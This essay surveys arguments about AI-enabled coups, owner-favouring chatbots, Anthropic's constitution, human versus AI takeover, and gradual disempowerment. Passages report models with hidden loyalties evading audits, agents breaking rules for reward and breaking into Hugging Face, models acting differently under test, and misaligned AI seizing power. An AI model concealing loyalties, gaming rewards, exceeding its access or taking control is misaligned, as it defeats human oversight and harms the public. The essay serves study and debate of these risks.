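Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how such an owner might seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. When enough of them refuse, a coup fails or a dictator falls. If AI systems could do these jobs and were loyal to one person or a small group, that person or group could seize and keep power without anyone else's support.

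Suppose a plot needs ten commanders to obey, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 per cent. If the commanders are replaced by ten copies of one AI system that always behave alike, with the same chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is 80 per cent.

Real commanders don't decide independently. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how civilian control could fail, draws on research by Singh, who found that coups depend heavily on what members of the armed forces expect one another to do. Units are more likely to comply when somebody already seems to be in charge. The true figure for human commanders could therefore be well above 11 per cent, but plotters have to convince them that somebody is in charge, and that can fail. With an obedient AI, plotters wouldn't have to persuade each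 copy that the others would comply.

Two further conditions would make a seizure of power easier. First, AI systems might have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the government or the public but siding with one person during the seizure. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models built to have secret loyalties and found that outside audits seldom detected the loyalties, while checks of the training data did. Second, a small group might have exclusive access to the best systems. Nobody else could then match the group's abilities, and outsiders might not even know what systems it had.

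A ruler with AI would still depend on others. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* cites Svolik's work on why rulers both need and fear the people who use force on their behalf. Replacing those people with AI could make the state stronger, but the ruler would then depend on the AI systems and the companies that supply them. An engineer with access to the model might be as dangerous to a dictator as a general used to be. This threat could make a dictator less secure, but the public wouldn't benefit much if the engineer took his place.

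Armies and ministries still run mostly on people, so the argument is about what could happen as more of their work is automated. It also covers only deliberate seizures of power, but people could gradually lose their bargaining power without anyone seizing control.

### Chatbots that favour their owners

There is better evidence that AI systems sometimes favour their owners, which is a much milder problem. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released the chatbot Grok 4. The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025) reported that the chatbot sometimes looked up Musk's position on an issue before giving its own.

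The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt, which he describes in *Grok* (Willison, 2025). He asked the chatbot who it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word. It searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, wrote in its visible reasoning that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel".

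Grok didn't always do this. Another user's Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked who "one" should support, Grok ran more general searches and wrote a long comparison of the two sides.

Willison found nothing about Musk in xAI's instructions to Grok, and he thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended it to look up Musk's views. xAI similarly explained that when somebody asked for Grok's opinion, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that xAI had made it, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said. The company added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis and not on the beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

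Grok looked up its owner's opinions and repeated one of them, which is far from a takeover. It had no hidden plan and no power over anybody. Its searches were visible, users noticed within days, and the company responded within a week. But the case shows that a model can defer to its owner without being told to. It also shows how much one company can change a model's behavior by editing a line of text, and xAI could have used the same method to make Grok more deferential.

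Other models besides Grok have such a bias. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked for their views in 25 ways. Another AI system scored how favourable the answers were. Finke and Casper measured whether models were more favourable to their own maker than expected, given how they treated other companies and how other models treated their maker.

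On Finke and Casper's scale, 0 means no favouritism and 1 means a model is always entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. xAI's models averaged 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no evidence of favouritism in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. *Value Leakage* (2026) also suggests that the bias isn't universal. On one question about the future of AI, two of OpenAI's models showed no sign of favouring their maker, and a Google model leaned slightly against Google.

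At all four companies whose models showed a measurable bias, the newest model was the least biased. That might be real progress, but newer models may also be better at recognising a test. Nobody knows what caused the bias, but users get the same slanted answers whether a company trained it in deliberately or by accident, or a model picked up the goal of protecting its maker by itself.

A bias this small is hard to notice in a single conversation, and Finke and Casper needed a large statistical test to find it. Every copy of a model has the same slant, whereas journalists' prejudices differ from one another. That could matter for public opinion well before anyone could use AI for a coup. But this bias concerns companies' reputations, and we can't infer from it whether the same models would help their makers break the law.

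### What a company's rule for its own model can secure

Anthropic has told its Claude models not to help concentrate power illegitimately. The instruction is in a 79-page "constitution" published in January 2026, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and its reasons for them. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that the constitution requires Claude not to "kill or disempower" humanity. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, quotes another passage, which compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power in this way "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

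This responds directly to the danger that AI will replace the people who might have refused. If it worked, it could be a better safeguard than human conscience, because copies that always behave alike would all refuse, and plotters couldn't simply look for a more willing one.

But Claude would refuse only if the training had worked and nobody had undone it. Anthropic decides what the constitution contains and can retrain its models. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft on extremely difficult questions. Keeping it easy to amend is sensible while Anthropic is still learning what works, but it also lets the company remove the rule against helping Anthropic seize power whenever it wants.

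The rule could still make it harder to seize power. An executive who wanted Claude's help would first have to get the model retrained, and so would still depend on engineers, who could object, resign or tell the press. The rule might also stop an employee or customer who couldn't retrain the model. It would do less to stop a few people who controlled the training themselves, particularly if AI did most of the engineering.

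The constitution doesn't cover every model either. Anthropic writes in it that some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit the document, and told *Time* that it wouldn't necessarily train models for the US military on it. Abiri finds this extraordinary, because the comparison with a soldier's conscience then may not apply to the models soldiers use.

A dispute the next month showed that Anthropic's contract, rather than the constitution, restrained those models. According to Abiri, the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government then named Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had never given to an American company, and Anthropic sued. In March, American forces were still using Claude to help identify targets in Iran, because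 it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove.

Anthropic did resist, and resisting did it some harm. Abiri credits it with resisting more forcefully than any other major AI company has, but he doesn't think decisions about war should depend on one chief executive's courage. The episode also suggests that a company may lose practical control over how a government uses its model once the government depends on that model.

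Abiri's broader objection is that Anthropic alone chose Claude's values. Under the constitution, Anthropic's instructions outrank those of businesses that build on Claude, and those businesses' instructions outrank users'. A writer for Lawfare also complains that the word "constitution" lends the authority of public law to a corporate product. Anthropic showed it can involve the public in 2023, when it helped ask about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI. These overlapped with its own by only about half. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and performed just as well on tests of language and reasoning. Abiri points out that the 2026 constitution doesn't mention this experiment.

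Public involvement would make the rules more legitimate, but it wouldn't ensure that they're enforced. Even if Anthropic had adopted the public's principles word for word, it could later have trained a model on different ones.

### Whether rivals, decency or the law would prevent a takeover

If several companies or countries had comparable AI, each might stop the others from taking over. Governments have long divided their armed forces to make coups harder, and *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* considers the equivalent for AI. It finds that division helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery.

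Suppose the courts, the national guard and parliament could each reverse a seizure of power, and each used AI from a different company. If all three companies rented computers from the same supplier, whoever controlled that supplier could shut down all three AI systems at once, so the institutions would not be independent safeguards. The number of rival AI companies is therefore a poor measure of how safe a country is. Assessing its safety also requires checking which suppliers, networks and officials the companies have in common.

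Rivalry between countries protects people even less. Two governments with equally good AI might be unable to conquer each other, but each could still rule its own citizens without their consent. More competitors can also make a race more dangerous, according to the formal models. Dividing power among AI systems makes the most sense if something else limits how fast their owners develop them.

The people in charge of AI may behave decently. Most of those who run AI companies have shown no sign of wanting to rule the world, and companies now train their models to refuse some requests even from their own staff. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this protection unstable because it depends either on the designers' goodwill or on someone else's control over the designers. A government or owner strong enough to keep designers honest would also be strong enough to make them do something terrible.

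The people in control would also have to stay decent, and so would their successors. If each person who took charge had a 5 per cent chance of abusing the power, the chance that at least one of ten successive leaders would abuse it is about 40 per cent. A single irreversible abuse could be enough to disempower everyone else. OpenAI's other founders faced a version of this problem with Musk in 2017.

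Law is a better answer than decency, but laws depend on people to enforce them. A court can order a president to leave office, but somebody has to remove him if he refuses. If the police and the army were AI systems that obeyed the president, the order would have very little effect. The Pentagon dispute also shows that legality can be a low standard, since Anthropic was refusing uses that the government wanted as "lawful purposes".

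Law can do more before anyone has that kind of AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recommend risk assessments by outsiders with full access to a company's systems, and clear liability for harm. They also want companies to document how they balance their own interests against those of users and the public. Inspectors who could examine training data would have a better chance of finding hidden loyalties.

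Most of these measures would also reduce the risk of AI takeover, as would slowing the race. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think social arrangements have more influence over misuse than over a sudden AI takeover. Once a sufficiently powerful misaligned AI has escaped human control, institutions can't do much about it. Whether a person can misuse an obedient AI depends on who has access, who is watching and who can stop them. People would have to settle these questions of control while those who might abuse the technology still needed other people's cooperation.

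## Whether rule by a few people would be better or worse than rule by AI

Many defenders of the mootness argument assume that an AI that obeys anyone at all would be better than one that obeys no one. If they are right, preventing an AI takeover should come first, even if that makes a dictatorship more likely.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, argued in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. He said people in the field had usually thought otherwise because they expected a victorious AI to have completely alien values, so that nothing good would come of the future even if people survived. They thought a human dictator could satisfy every selfish wish and still have most of the universe left over, and might use it to build something great. Davidson said the question was "a bit more complicated"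 than that.

### Whether AI systems are kinder than people

Davidson starts by comparing a typical AI system with a typical person. People often fall short of their own moral standards, partly because selfishness and cruelty benefited their ancestors, whereas developers can choose to reward honesty and patience in an AI. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), makes a bolder claim, describing AI systems as "already nicer, friendlier, and more reflective than people". The blogger would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to do the job.

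The evidence that AI models are unusually scrupulous is mostly that they give more reasonable answers than most people do when asked about important decisions. Some models' behavior while working is evidence against this. Rendall and colleagues report that some AI systems knowingly break rules to earn reward. They cite an August 2026 investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, into how OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

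Rendall and his co-authors add that the most advanced models can often tell when somebody is testing them, and sometimes behave differently as a result. People also behave better when somebody is watching, but there are thousands of years of evidence about what people do with power, and nothing comparable for AI. Future models may also be less like today's polite chatbots if developers train them mainly to get results on long tasks.

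The evidence from 2026 only partly supports Davidson's starting point. Models are probably more patient and courteous in conversation than most people, but that doesn't show they would be kinder rulers.

### What a takeover reveals about the winner

Even if a typical AI were kinder than a typical person, an AI that took over wouldn't be typical. An AI that seizes power against its makers' wishes is probably badly misaligned, and a person who seizes power is probably unusually ruthless. A takeover is therefore evidence of bad character in whoever carried it out, and it could be stronger evidence against an AI than against a person.

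An invented example shows how this could reverse the comparison. Take 1,000 AI systems and 1,000 people, and score the future each would create if it ruled, with 0 for extinction and 1 for the best achievable future:

| | Number | Value of the future under their rule | Number who would seize power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind AI systems | 900 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Misaligned AI systems | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Decent people | 700 | 0.6 | 10 |
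| Ruthless people | 300 | 0.3 | 90 |

An AI picked at random would create a future worth 0.72 on average, and a person picked at random would create one worth 0.51. But among the 50 AI systems that would seize power, the average is (10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0)/50, or 0.16. Among the 100 people who would, it is (10 × 0.6 + 90 × 0.3)/100, or 0.33. So a human takeover would be better on average than an AI takeover, even though AI systems are better than people overall.

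The result depends on how bad the worst rulers are. If a ruthless person's rule were worth 0.1 instead of 0.3, the average human takeover would be worth 0.15, slightly less than the average AI takeover. If a misaligned AI's rule were worth 0.25 instead of 0, the average AI takeover would be worth 0.36, higher than the original figure for people.

Critics of Davidson's argument have focused on those two values, replying that we know much less about what an AI would want than what a person would, and that an AI's aims might have nothing to do with what people care about. A dictator usually has friends or children, enjoys some of the things other people enjoy and wants at least some people to do well. On this view, 0 is a reasonable guess for a misaligned AI, and 0.3 may not be too generous for a ruthless person.

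This is a good reason to expect human takeover to be better on average, but not a conclusive one. AI systems learn from huge amounts of human writing, so their values may be less alien than the critics fear. An AI might also have gone wrong in only one respect. Suppose its designers tried to teach it to care about people and to accept correction, but it learned only the first. It might seize power because it thought people were about to destroy themselves, and then treat them well. It would be misaligned by its designers' standard, but its rule could be far better than a cruel person's.

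A person's decision to seize power might also reveal less about their character than it seems to. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite the view that many people would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do so securely. Suppose half the decent people in the example would do it, along with all the ruthless ones. The average human takeover would then be worth 0.46. But the people who get the chance aren't a random sample. Many will have spent years competing for high office or the top job at a company. In episode 46 of the AI risk podcast *AXRP* (2025), Davidson says that very many people want more power and that many of them will have a lot of control over AI by default.

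The same reasoning makes it harder to rely on Soares's expectation that the winners would hand the future back to humanity. He was thinking of people who solve alignment to prevent a disaster. Someone who had overthrown a government to get power would be much less likely to give it up.

Davidson is uncertain which would be worse. On AXRP he ranked coups that use AI second in importance, behind AI takeover, but said that preventing coups is probably the better use of extra effort because so few people work on it. The ranking doesn't settle which would be worse, since importance depends on likelihood as well as severity. He told 80,000 Hours that the most likely scenario is that AI turns out to be easy to align, with small hiccups, which would make people a larger share of the remaining danger.

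### Better or worse for whom

The scores in the example are for whole futures, but most people would want to know what would happen to them. Someone with no part in either takeover would lose all political power in both cases, so their main questions would be whether they would survive and how the new ruler would treat them.

YonatanK, a software developer who posts on the forum LessWrong, claims that obedient AI is as lethal as misaligned AI for the average person. Once machines do most of the work, the people who own them no longer need a large population. They might also have automated weapons that could kill most people, perhaps well before anyone builds AGI. They wouldn't have to risk their own lives, because an AI that made a plague for them could also make them a vaccine. With their rivals dead, they could stop developing AI before it became dangerous to them, and the Earth could easily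 support the few people left.

YonatanK compares the risks of AI to those of the first atomic bomb. Misaligned AI corresponds to the remote possibility, before the test in July 1945, that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. But a successful test made it likely that somebody would drop an atomic bomb on a city, and the people who later died that way were killed by a bomb that worked as intended.

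This is a serious objection to the idea that everyone shares the benefits if alignment succeeds. But YonatanK goes too far in writing that alignment makes "no difference" to the average person's chance of survival. That would be true only if obedient AI almost always led to mass killing. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody uses aligned AI to take over, and half of such rulers would kill most people. A bystander's overall chance of being killed by such a ruler is then at most 10 per cent. If misaligned AI had an 80 per cent chance of taking over and always killed everyone, alignment would reduce the bystander's risk of dying in a takeover from 80 per cent to at most 10 per cent.

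A ruler who doesn't need people might also have no wish to kill them, because feeding everyone would cost very little in a fully automated economy. But dictators have killed people they could easily have fed, so the low cost is a weak guarantee that people would be spared.

A reader suggested that the only workable alignment methods might be ones that stop AI from harming people in general. An AI that was safe for its owner would then be safe for everyone else. YonatanK answered that people in a winner-take-all contest would avoid such methods as long as they thought a less restrictive one might work. That seems true of the people we should worry about most, although they might not find another method.

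YonatanK argues that people usually accept some risk of misalignment because they expect to share in the rewards of AI, and that they should accept less if they could be killed even when alignment succeeds. Anyone who wants to avoid being killed in either case therefore has a reason to join those who fear misaligned AI in opposing AI development. YonatanK doesn't mean this to show that misalignment is a minor problem.

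Members of the ruling group would see the choice differently, because they would lose everything in an AI takeover, but a human takeover would give them more wealth and power than anyone has ever had. They would therefore have strong reasons to work on alignment and to tell the public that everyone has the same interest in it.

But many people who expect to belong to the ruling group could be wrong. In the 80,000 Hours interview, host Rob Wiblin pointed out that AI could let a handful of Chinese leaders rule without the generals or the thousand or so most powerful members of the Communist Party. Davidson agreed that those people had reason to resist, and said that openness about whom AI obeys would help them see the danger in time. A general whom a robot army could replace should probably judge the question as someone outside the ruling group would.

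The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks an impartial judge of the long-term future would care less about who is in charge now than about what anyone eventually does with the universe. If a future run according to the right values is worth 1, the blogger guesses that one run by a compromise among reasonable moral theories would be worth less than 0.1. The blogger expects that if people stay in control, no particular moral view will guide the future, which would then be worth less than a tenth as much as the compromise. Even a fairly good democracy might therefore score below 0.01, so replacing it with a dictatorship couldn't lose much unless the dictatorship scored below 0.

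The blogger therefore wants people to hand most high-stakes decisions to AI eventually, but only after they have strong evidence that the AI isn't scheming, that its preferences are stable and that it will change its values in response to good arguments. The AI should also have done well with less important decisions, such as running a company. An AI that seized power would have skipped these tests, so the case for handing over power gives very little support to the idea that an AI takeover would be good.

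The figures are guesses, and, like MacAskill's low estimate of how good the future will be, they depend on a very demanding standard. Rendall and his co-authors also doubt that intelligence leads to good values, because philosophers disagree about whether all sufficiently intelligent beings would reach the same moral conclusions, and an AI that reached the right ones might not act on them.

An impartial judge might still see some value in a future without people if the AI systems that replaced them were conscious and happy, but this would not comfort a bystander who was about to die.

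### Outcomes worse than extinction

Extinction is the worst outcome considered so far, with a value of 0, but some futures might contain so much suffering that extinction would be better. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that such futures are about as serious and as likely as extinction.

This could happen through a near miss, in which developers almost succeed in aligning an AI but make a small mistake with terrible results. Brian Tomasik gives two simplified examples on his website, Reducing Suffering. In one, an AI has a perfect description of what people value, but an error reverses the sign, so it tries to create the worst possible world. In the other, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy beings, but its idea of happiness is slightly wrong, and it creates vast numbers of minds with severe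 mental illness.

He compares the reversed sign to a mistake in the 2016 American presidential campaign. An aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman asked a colleague whether an email warning about hackers was real. The colleague meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and he told the chairman to change his password. The hackers got into the account, which either a correct answer or complete gibberish would have prevented.

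Tomasik thinks this danger would be close to zero if nobody did any alignment research, because an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to create beings like us. Perfect alignment would also remove the danger. It is therefore highest somewhere in between, and more research could raise or lower it depending on how much people had already done.

Yudkowsky is more reassuring about accidents. His *Hyperexistential separation* argues that few goals would lead an AI to cause fates worse than death. With most simple goals, it would just kill everyone. It would keep people alive in misery only if it had that specific goal or could identify what people hate most. He therefore suggests that designers never teach early AI systems to distinguish death from anything worse, and label both simply as "bad". Then even an AI with its goals reversed wouldn't be able to single out the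 fates worse than death.

This advice conflicts with giving an early AI a complete understanding of human values, which Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would require. It also doesn't help much against cruel people. Extreme suffering is a narrow outcome that an accident is unlikely to produce, but a sadistic ruler with an obedient AI could produce it deliberately. In Cederborg's example, 1 per cent of people sincerely wanted to create a hell for everyone else. Tomasik notes that many Christians and Muslims have believed it just to torture most of humanity forever for having the wrong religion. He still thinks that basic human instincts, which an AI might lack, would probably prevent the very worst outcomes.

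Even a small chance of such a future could change the ranking. In the example, human takeovers were worth 0.33 on average and AI takeovers 0.16. Suppose 1 per cent of human takeovers led to a future 17 times as bad as the best one is good. The average human takeover would then be worth 0.99 × 0.33 − 0.01 × 17, or just under 0.16, so AI takeover would be slightly better. But a similar chance of a near miss in an AI takeover would reverse the ranking again. Nobody has good evidence about how likely these futures are or how much weight to give them, so it would be a mistake to rely on either ranking.

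Tomasik hopes the reversed sign is unrealistic, and engineers could guard against it by having independent teams check the AI's goals. He also isn't sure that nearly aligned AI would cause more suffering overall. It might care enough about people to avoid the worst kinds of pain, whereas an AI that cared only about paperclips might simulate beings in agony whenever that was useful.

These doubts matter for alignment research, because better alignment can make human takeover more likely. Suppose again that misaligned AI has an 80 per cent chance of taking over, and that somebody has a 20 per cent chance of using aligned AI to do so. Better alignment then reduces the expected harm unless a human takeover would be more than four times as bad as an AI takeover. If an AI takeover would kill everyone, a human takeover would have to be far worse than extinction to be that bad. For example, if extinction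 is worth 0 and a future without a takeover is worth 0.4, a human takeover would have to be worth less than −1.2.

An ordinary dictatorship, however brutal, probably wouldn't be that bad. So someone can think human takeover would be somewhat worse than AI takeover and still support alignment research. Tomasik thinks that even people who worry most about near misses probably have better options than doing less alignment research, such as studying how to keep AI designs well away from the worst outcomes.

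## How people could lose power gradually as AI replaces their work

People could also lose power without any person or AI seizing it, because institutions could gradually stop depending on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Companies, governments and individuals would each hand more and more of their work to AI for ordinary reasons, until people could no longer change the direction of their civilisation.

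If that is right, people can't avert catastrophe first and settle who benefits from AI later, because the loss of wages and bargaining power would be how the catastrophe happened.

### Why institutions have served people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and his co-authors think these actions matter less than an influence hardly anyone notices, which people have because institutions depend on their work, money and cooperation. That dependence means institutions have to keep most people fed, educated and fairly willing to cooperate. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, told 80,000 Hours.

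In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. Businesses such as cafés depend on customers with money, and most customers earn that money by doing useful work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved to other ones. A calculator does sums, for example, but somebody still has to know which sums to do. AI may be able to do both. It can also work all night, and anyone with enough computers can copy it. Firms that insisted on human judgment would then lose business to firms that didn't. Once people expect AI to take over a skill, fewer of them learn it, which makes employers more dependent on AI.

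Rising wages wouldn't prove that workers were safe. In a simple model that Kulveit and his co-authors base on work by Korinek and Suh, wages grow at first, then collapse before AI can do every task. After that, people might still get richer from shares or government payments while having steadily less say over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and many people would struggle to afford necessities even though the economy was very rich.

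Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This is one reason they built schools and extended the vote. AI could generate the tax revenue and do much of the policing and administration. It could also draft and interpret laws, which might become so complicated that nobody could challenge them without an AI's help.

People could also lose influence over culture. Only people used to spread beliefs, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Duvenaud gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that he says rejected both violence and sex. If AI systems wrote most of the news and stories, kept people company and talked to other AI systems, a belief could spread no matter how badly it affected people.

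Kulveit and his co-authors see a small early case in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, later models learned from those posts, and a few lines of text can now prompt other companies' models to behave similarly. But a personality that chatbots can imitate is far from being a culture that harms people. This is the most speculative part of the paper.

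### A state that no longer lives on wages

A government could become less dependent on its citizens even while everyone got richer. Suppose a country has a national income of 100, with workers earning 60 in wages and owners earning 40 in profits. The government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent. AI then triples national income, but wages fall to 30 and profits rise to 270. The government keeps the same tax rates and starts paying workers a basic income, a regular payment without conditions.

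| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 18 | 9 |
| Tax from profits | 8 | 54 |
| Total revenue | 26 | 63 |
| Basic income | 0 | 35 |
| Workers' income after tax, with basic income | 42 | 56 |
| Revenue lost if half of all workers strike | 13 (50%) | 4.5 (7%) |

Workers are a third richer than before, and even after paying the basic income the government has slightly more to spend on everything else. But a strike now threatens much less of the government's revenue. In the first column, half the country's machines stand idle when half the workers walk out, so the government loses half its revenue. In the second, AI firms keep operating during the strike. If three of those firms earned half of all profits, they would pay 27 of the 63 the government collects, so their threat to move abroad would put six times as much revenue at risk as the strike.

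Workers also get 35 of their 56 from a basic income that the government can cut. The government used to lose tax revenue in the long run if it neglected schools, because badly educated workers earn less, but now it would lose very little. Citizens can still vote, and a party that cut the basic income would probably lose the next election. But a government that ignored the result would have much less to fear from citizens than it used to.

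Some economists doubt that AI will shrink the tax base. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026) that this would take a dramatic and lasting fall in workers' share of income. It considers such a fall highly unlikely because people who lose jobs to AI will probably find others. If workers keep their share, they keep their leverage. But a government with plenty of revenue can still stop depending on its citizens, as the example shows. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood expect that governments will have to move the main burden of taxation away from labour. That would protect the budget but make the government less dependent on people's work.

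Countries that live on oil offer some evidence. Kulveit and his co-authors note that their governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and that people who pay no tax take less part in politics. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where many citizens live comfortably. But they still can't vote out their rulers, which makes those two countries better examples for the argument. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's new source of income. But Norway still needs its workers, so its example doesn't show whether those institutions would survive if AI replaced them.

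### Why one institution might not rescue another

Governments regulate markets, and public opinion restrains governments, so if one of these began to fail people, the others might correct it. But Kulveit and his co-authors argue that the same connections can also spread the damage. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence the law and people's attitudes to smoking. AI companies with far larger profits could do the same to keep people from restricting automation.

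Efforts to help people could also make them rely more on an institution that was already weakening. If the government supported everyone who had lost their wages, they would depend on it more at a time when it needed them less. If it regulated what AI could tell people, to protect them from manipulation, it would gain power over what they knew. Kulveit and his co-authors admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

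### Whether owners would stay in charge

People who lost their wages could live on investments if they had any. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, a 2024 essay by L Rudolf L, argues that AI would lock people into the position they held when it arrived. A talented person without money can start a company today, but if AI has all the talent, anyone with money can buy it and talented people have little to sell. Rudolf imagines people in the future explaining their importance with "my uncle was technical staff at OpenAI". He later added that his main worry was that society would have less reason to care about people in general, while those already in power would become harder to remove. Many readers had taken the essay as advice about saving or a complaint about inequality.

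The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a more detailed case a year later in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). A hammer is useless without a worker to use it, so when the rich accumulate hammers, each new one earns less and workers' wages rise. This has kept capital accumulation from increasing inequality indefinitely. Robots that need no workers would remove that limit, and almost all income would go to whoever owned the robots.

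Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42, wealth scores 0.75 and shares in public companies score well over 0.9. The highest score on record for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If AI replaced human work, poor countries would lose their best way of catching up, which has been to give underused workers better equipment.

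Trammell and Patel therefore want a steeply progressive global tax on capital. They think redistribution should become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer have to let people keep their earnings to get them to work. But owners could move their capital more easily. Suppose two countries start with equal capital and owners put all new investment in the one with lower taxes. That country would have twice as much capital as the other in about a decade if capital earns 5 per cent a year, and within a year if it earns 100 per cent.

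Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Rudolf in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025) with eight reasons to doubt that wealth would stay where it was. The one he finds fairly likely is that governments would step in. Voters who tolerate billionaires now, while capitalism drives growth, might feel differently about immortal ones who do no work. He writes that if he were worried about a permanent class of the super-rich, his first priority would be to push AI companies back towards something like OpenAI's older structure, which capped investors' returns at 100 times their money and sent the rest to a non-profit. He also mentions working to keep the government democratic, assuming it would then introduce a wealth tax itself.

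In 2026 Alexander was more dismissive. His *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* called rule by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between human extinction and abundance for everyone. Even under oligarchs, he wrote half-jokingly, people would be fine, because Dario Amodei has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth and would own enough galaxies to give everybody a moon. One reader of Rudolf's essay was uncomfortable relying on the altruism of the rich towards distant strangers. That discomfort seems justified, since one man's pledge is weak evidence of what a whole class of owners would do over centuries, and people who depended on their gifts would have no way to make them keep giving.

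### The reply that property would not survive

Other critics answered Trammell and Patel with a version of the mootness argument. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the forecast's assumptions, including that people survive, that they still own most of the capital, and that everyone respects their property rights however much they own. He thinks how people would divide the wealth may be the wrong question about a world full of machines that outperform them at everything. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on property law against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. The LessWrong post *On owning galaxies* makes the same point with the Aztecs, whose claim to their gold didn't stop better-armed Spaniards from taking it.

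The critics' objection is a good reason not to buy shares in the hope of owning a galaxy. It does less damage to Trammell and Patel's essay, which explores what would follow if AI made capital a full substitute for labour. The critics have shown only that ownership might be worthless without the power to enforce it, which makes the distribution of that power more important, at least if someone can control AI.

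Mowshowitz then accepts the essay's premises for the sake of argument and reaches a conclusion similar to that of Kulveit and his co-authors. He says a very small tax could make everybody rich, but people with no capital or leverage would be living on charity. Voters without economic or military strength would probably no longer be the main source of real power.

In a comment on *On owning galaxies*, Alexander argued that property could survive. Companies currently train AI to follow a published set of rules, obey the law and defer to a board. If that training still worked on superintelligence, the existing order might continue because nobody had the time or the authority to replace it. A chief executive who wanted the AI for himself would need many people to keep quiet. Another commenter asked whether it would be as hard for a whole company to turn its AI against everyone else.

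Even if the law held, owners might lose control gradually. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that humanity wouldn't by default keep living off its investments in a competitive AI economy, even if it owned everything at the start. One possible reason, given by Mowshowitz, is that AI systems allowed to own property would probably earn the best returns. Suppose they started with 1 per cent of all capital and reinvested everything, so that their capital grew by 30 per cent a year. If people spent part of their returns and their capital grew by 20 per cent a year, AI systems would own more than half of the total after 58 years. People would by then be about 39,000 times as rich as at the start, so many might not object to owning the smaller share.

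A law against AI owning property would block this route. But it wouldn't help owners who could no longer understand their investment choices and so let AI make all of them. They would still own the capital, but they wouldn't be directing it.

### Income without control

How AI's gains are shared could greatly affect how much power people have. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control they would give citizens over the machines that produce their income. A basic income gives them almost none beyond their votes in elections. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares for everyone and can vote as a shareholder, even in companies that move abroad. Under universal basic capital, citizens own the shares themselves, so they don't depend on a government to pass on the dividends. But a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively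 might give people more influence than millions of small shareholders would have. Shares can also come without votes, as the public shares in the windfall clause would have.

At the far end of Trammell and Ho's ranking, each citizen would own some machinery with a switch to turn it off. People who could no longer strike by withholding their labour could switch off their robots instead. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and would be very risky with critical infrastructure. Trammell and Patel had similarly suggested that power may come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them. Letting millions of people each do serious damage seems a dangerous way to protect democracy, but the proposal does show how much power people have had from being able to strike.

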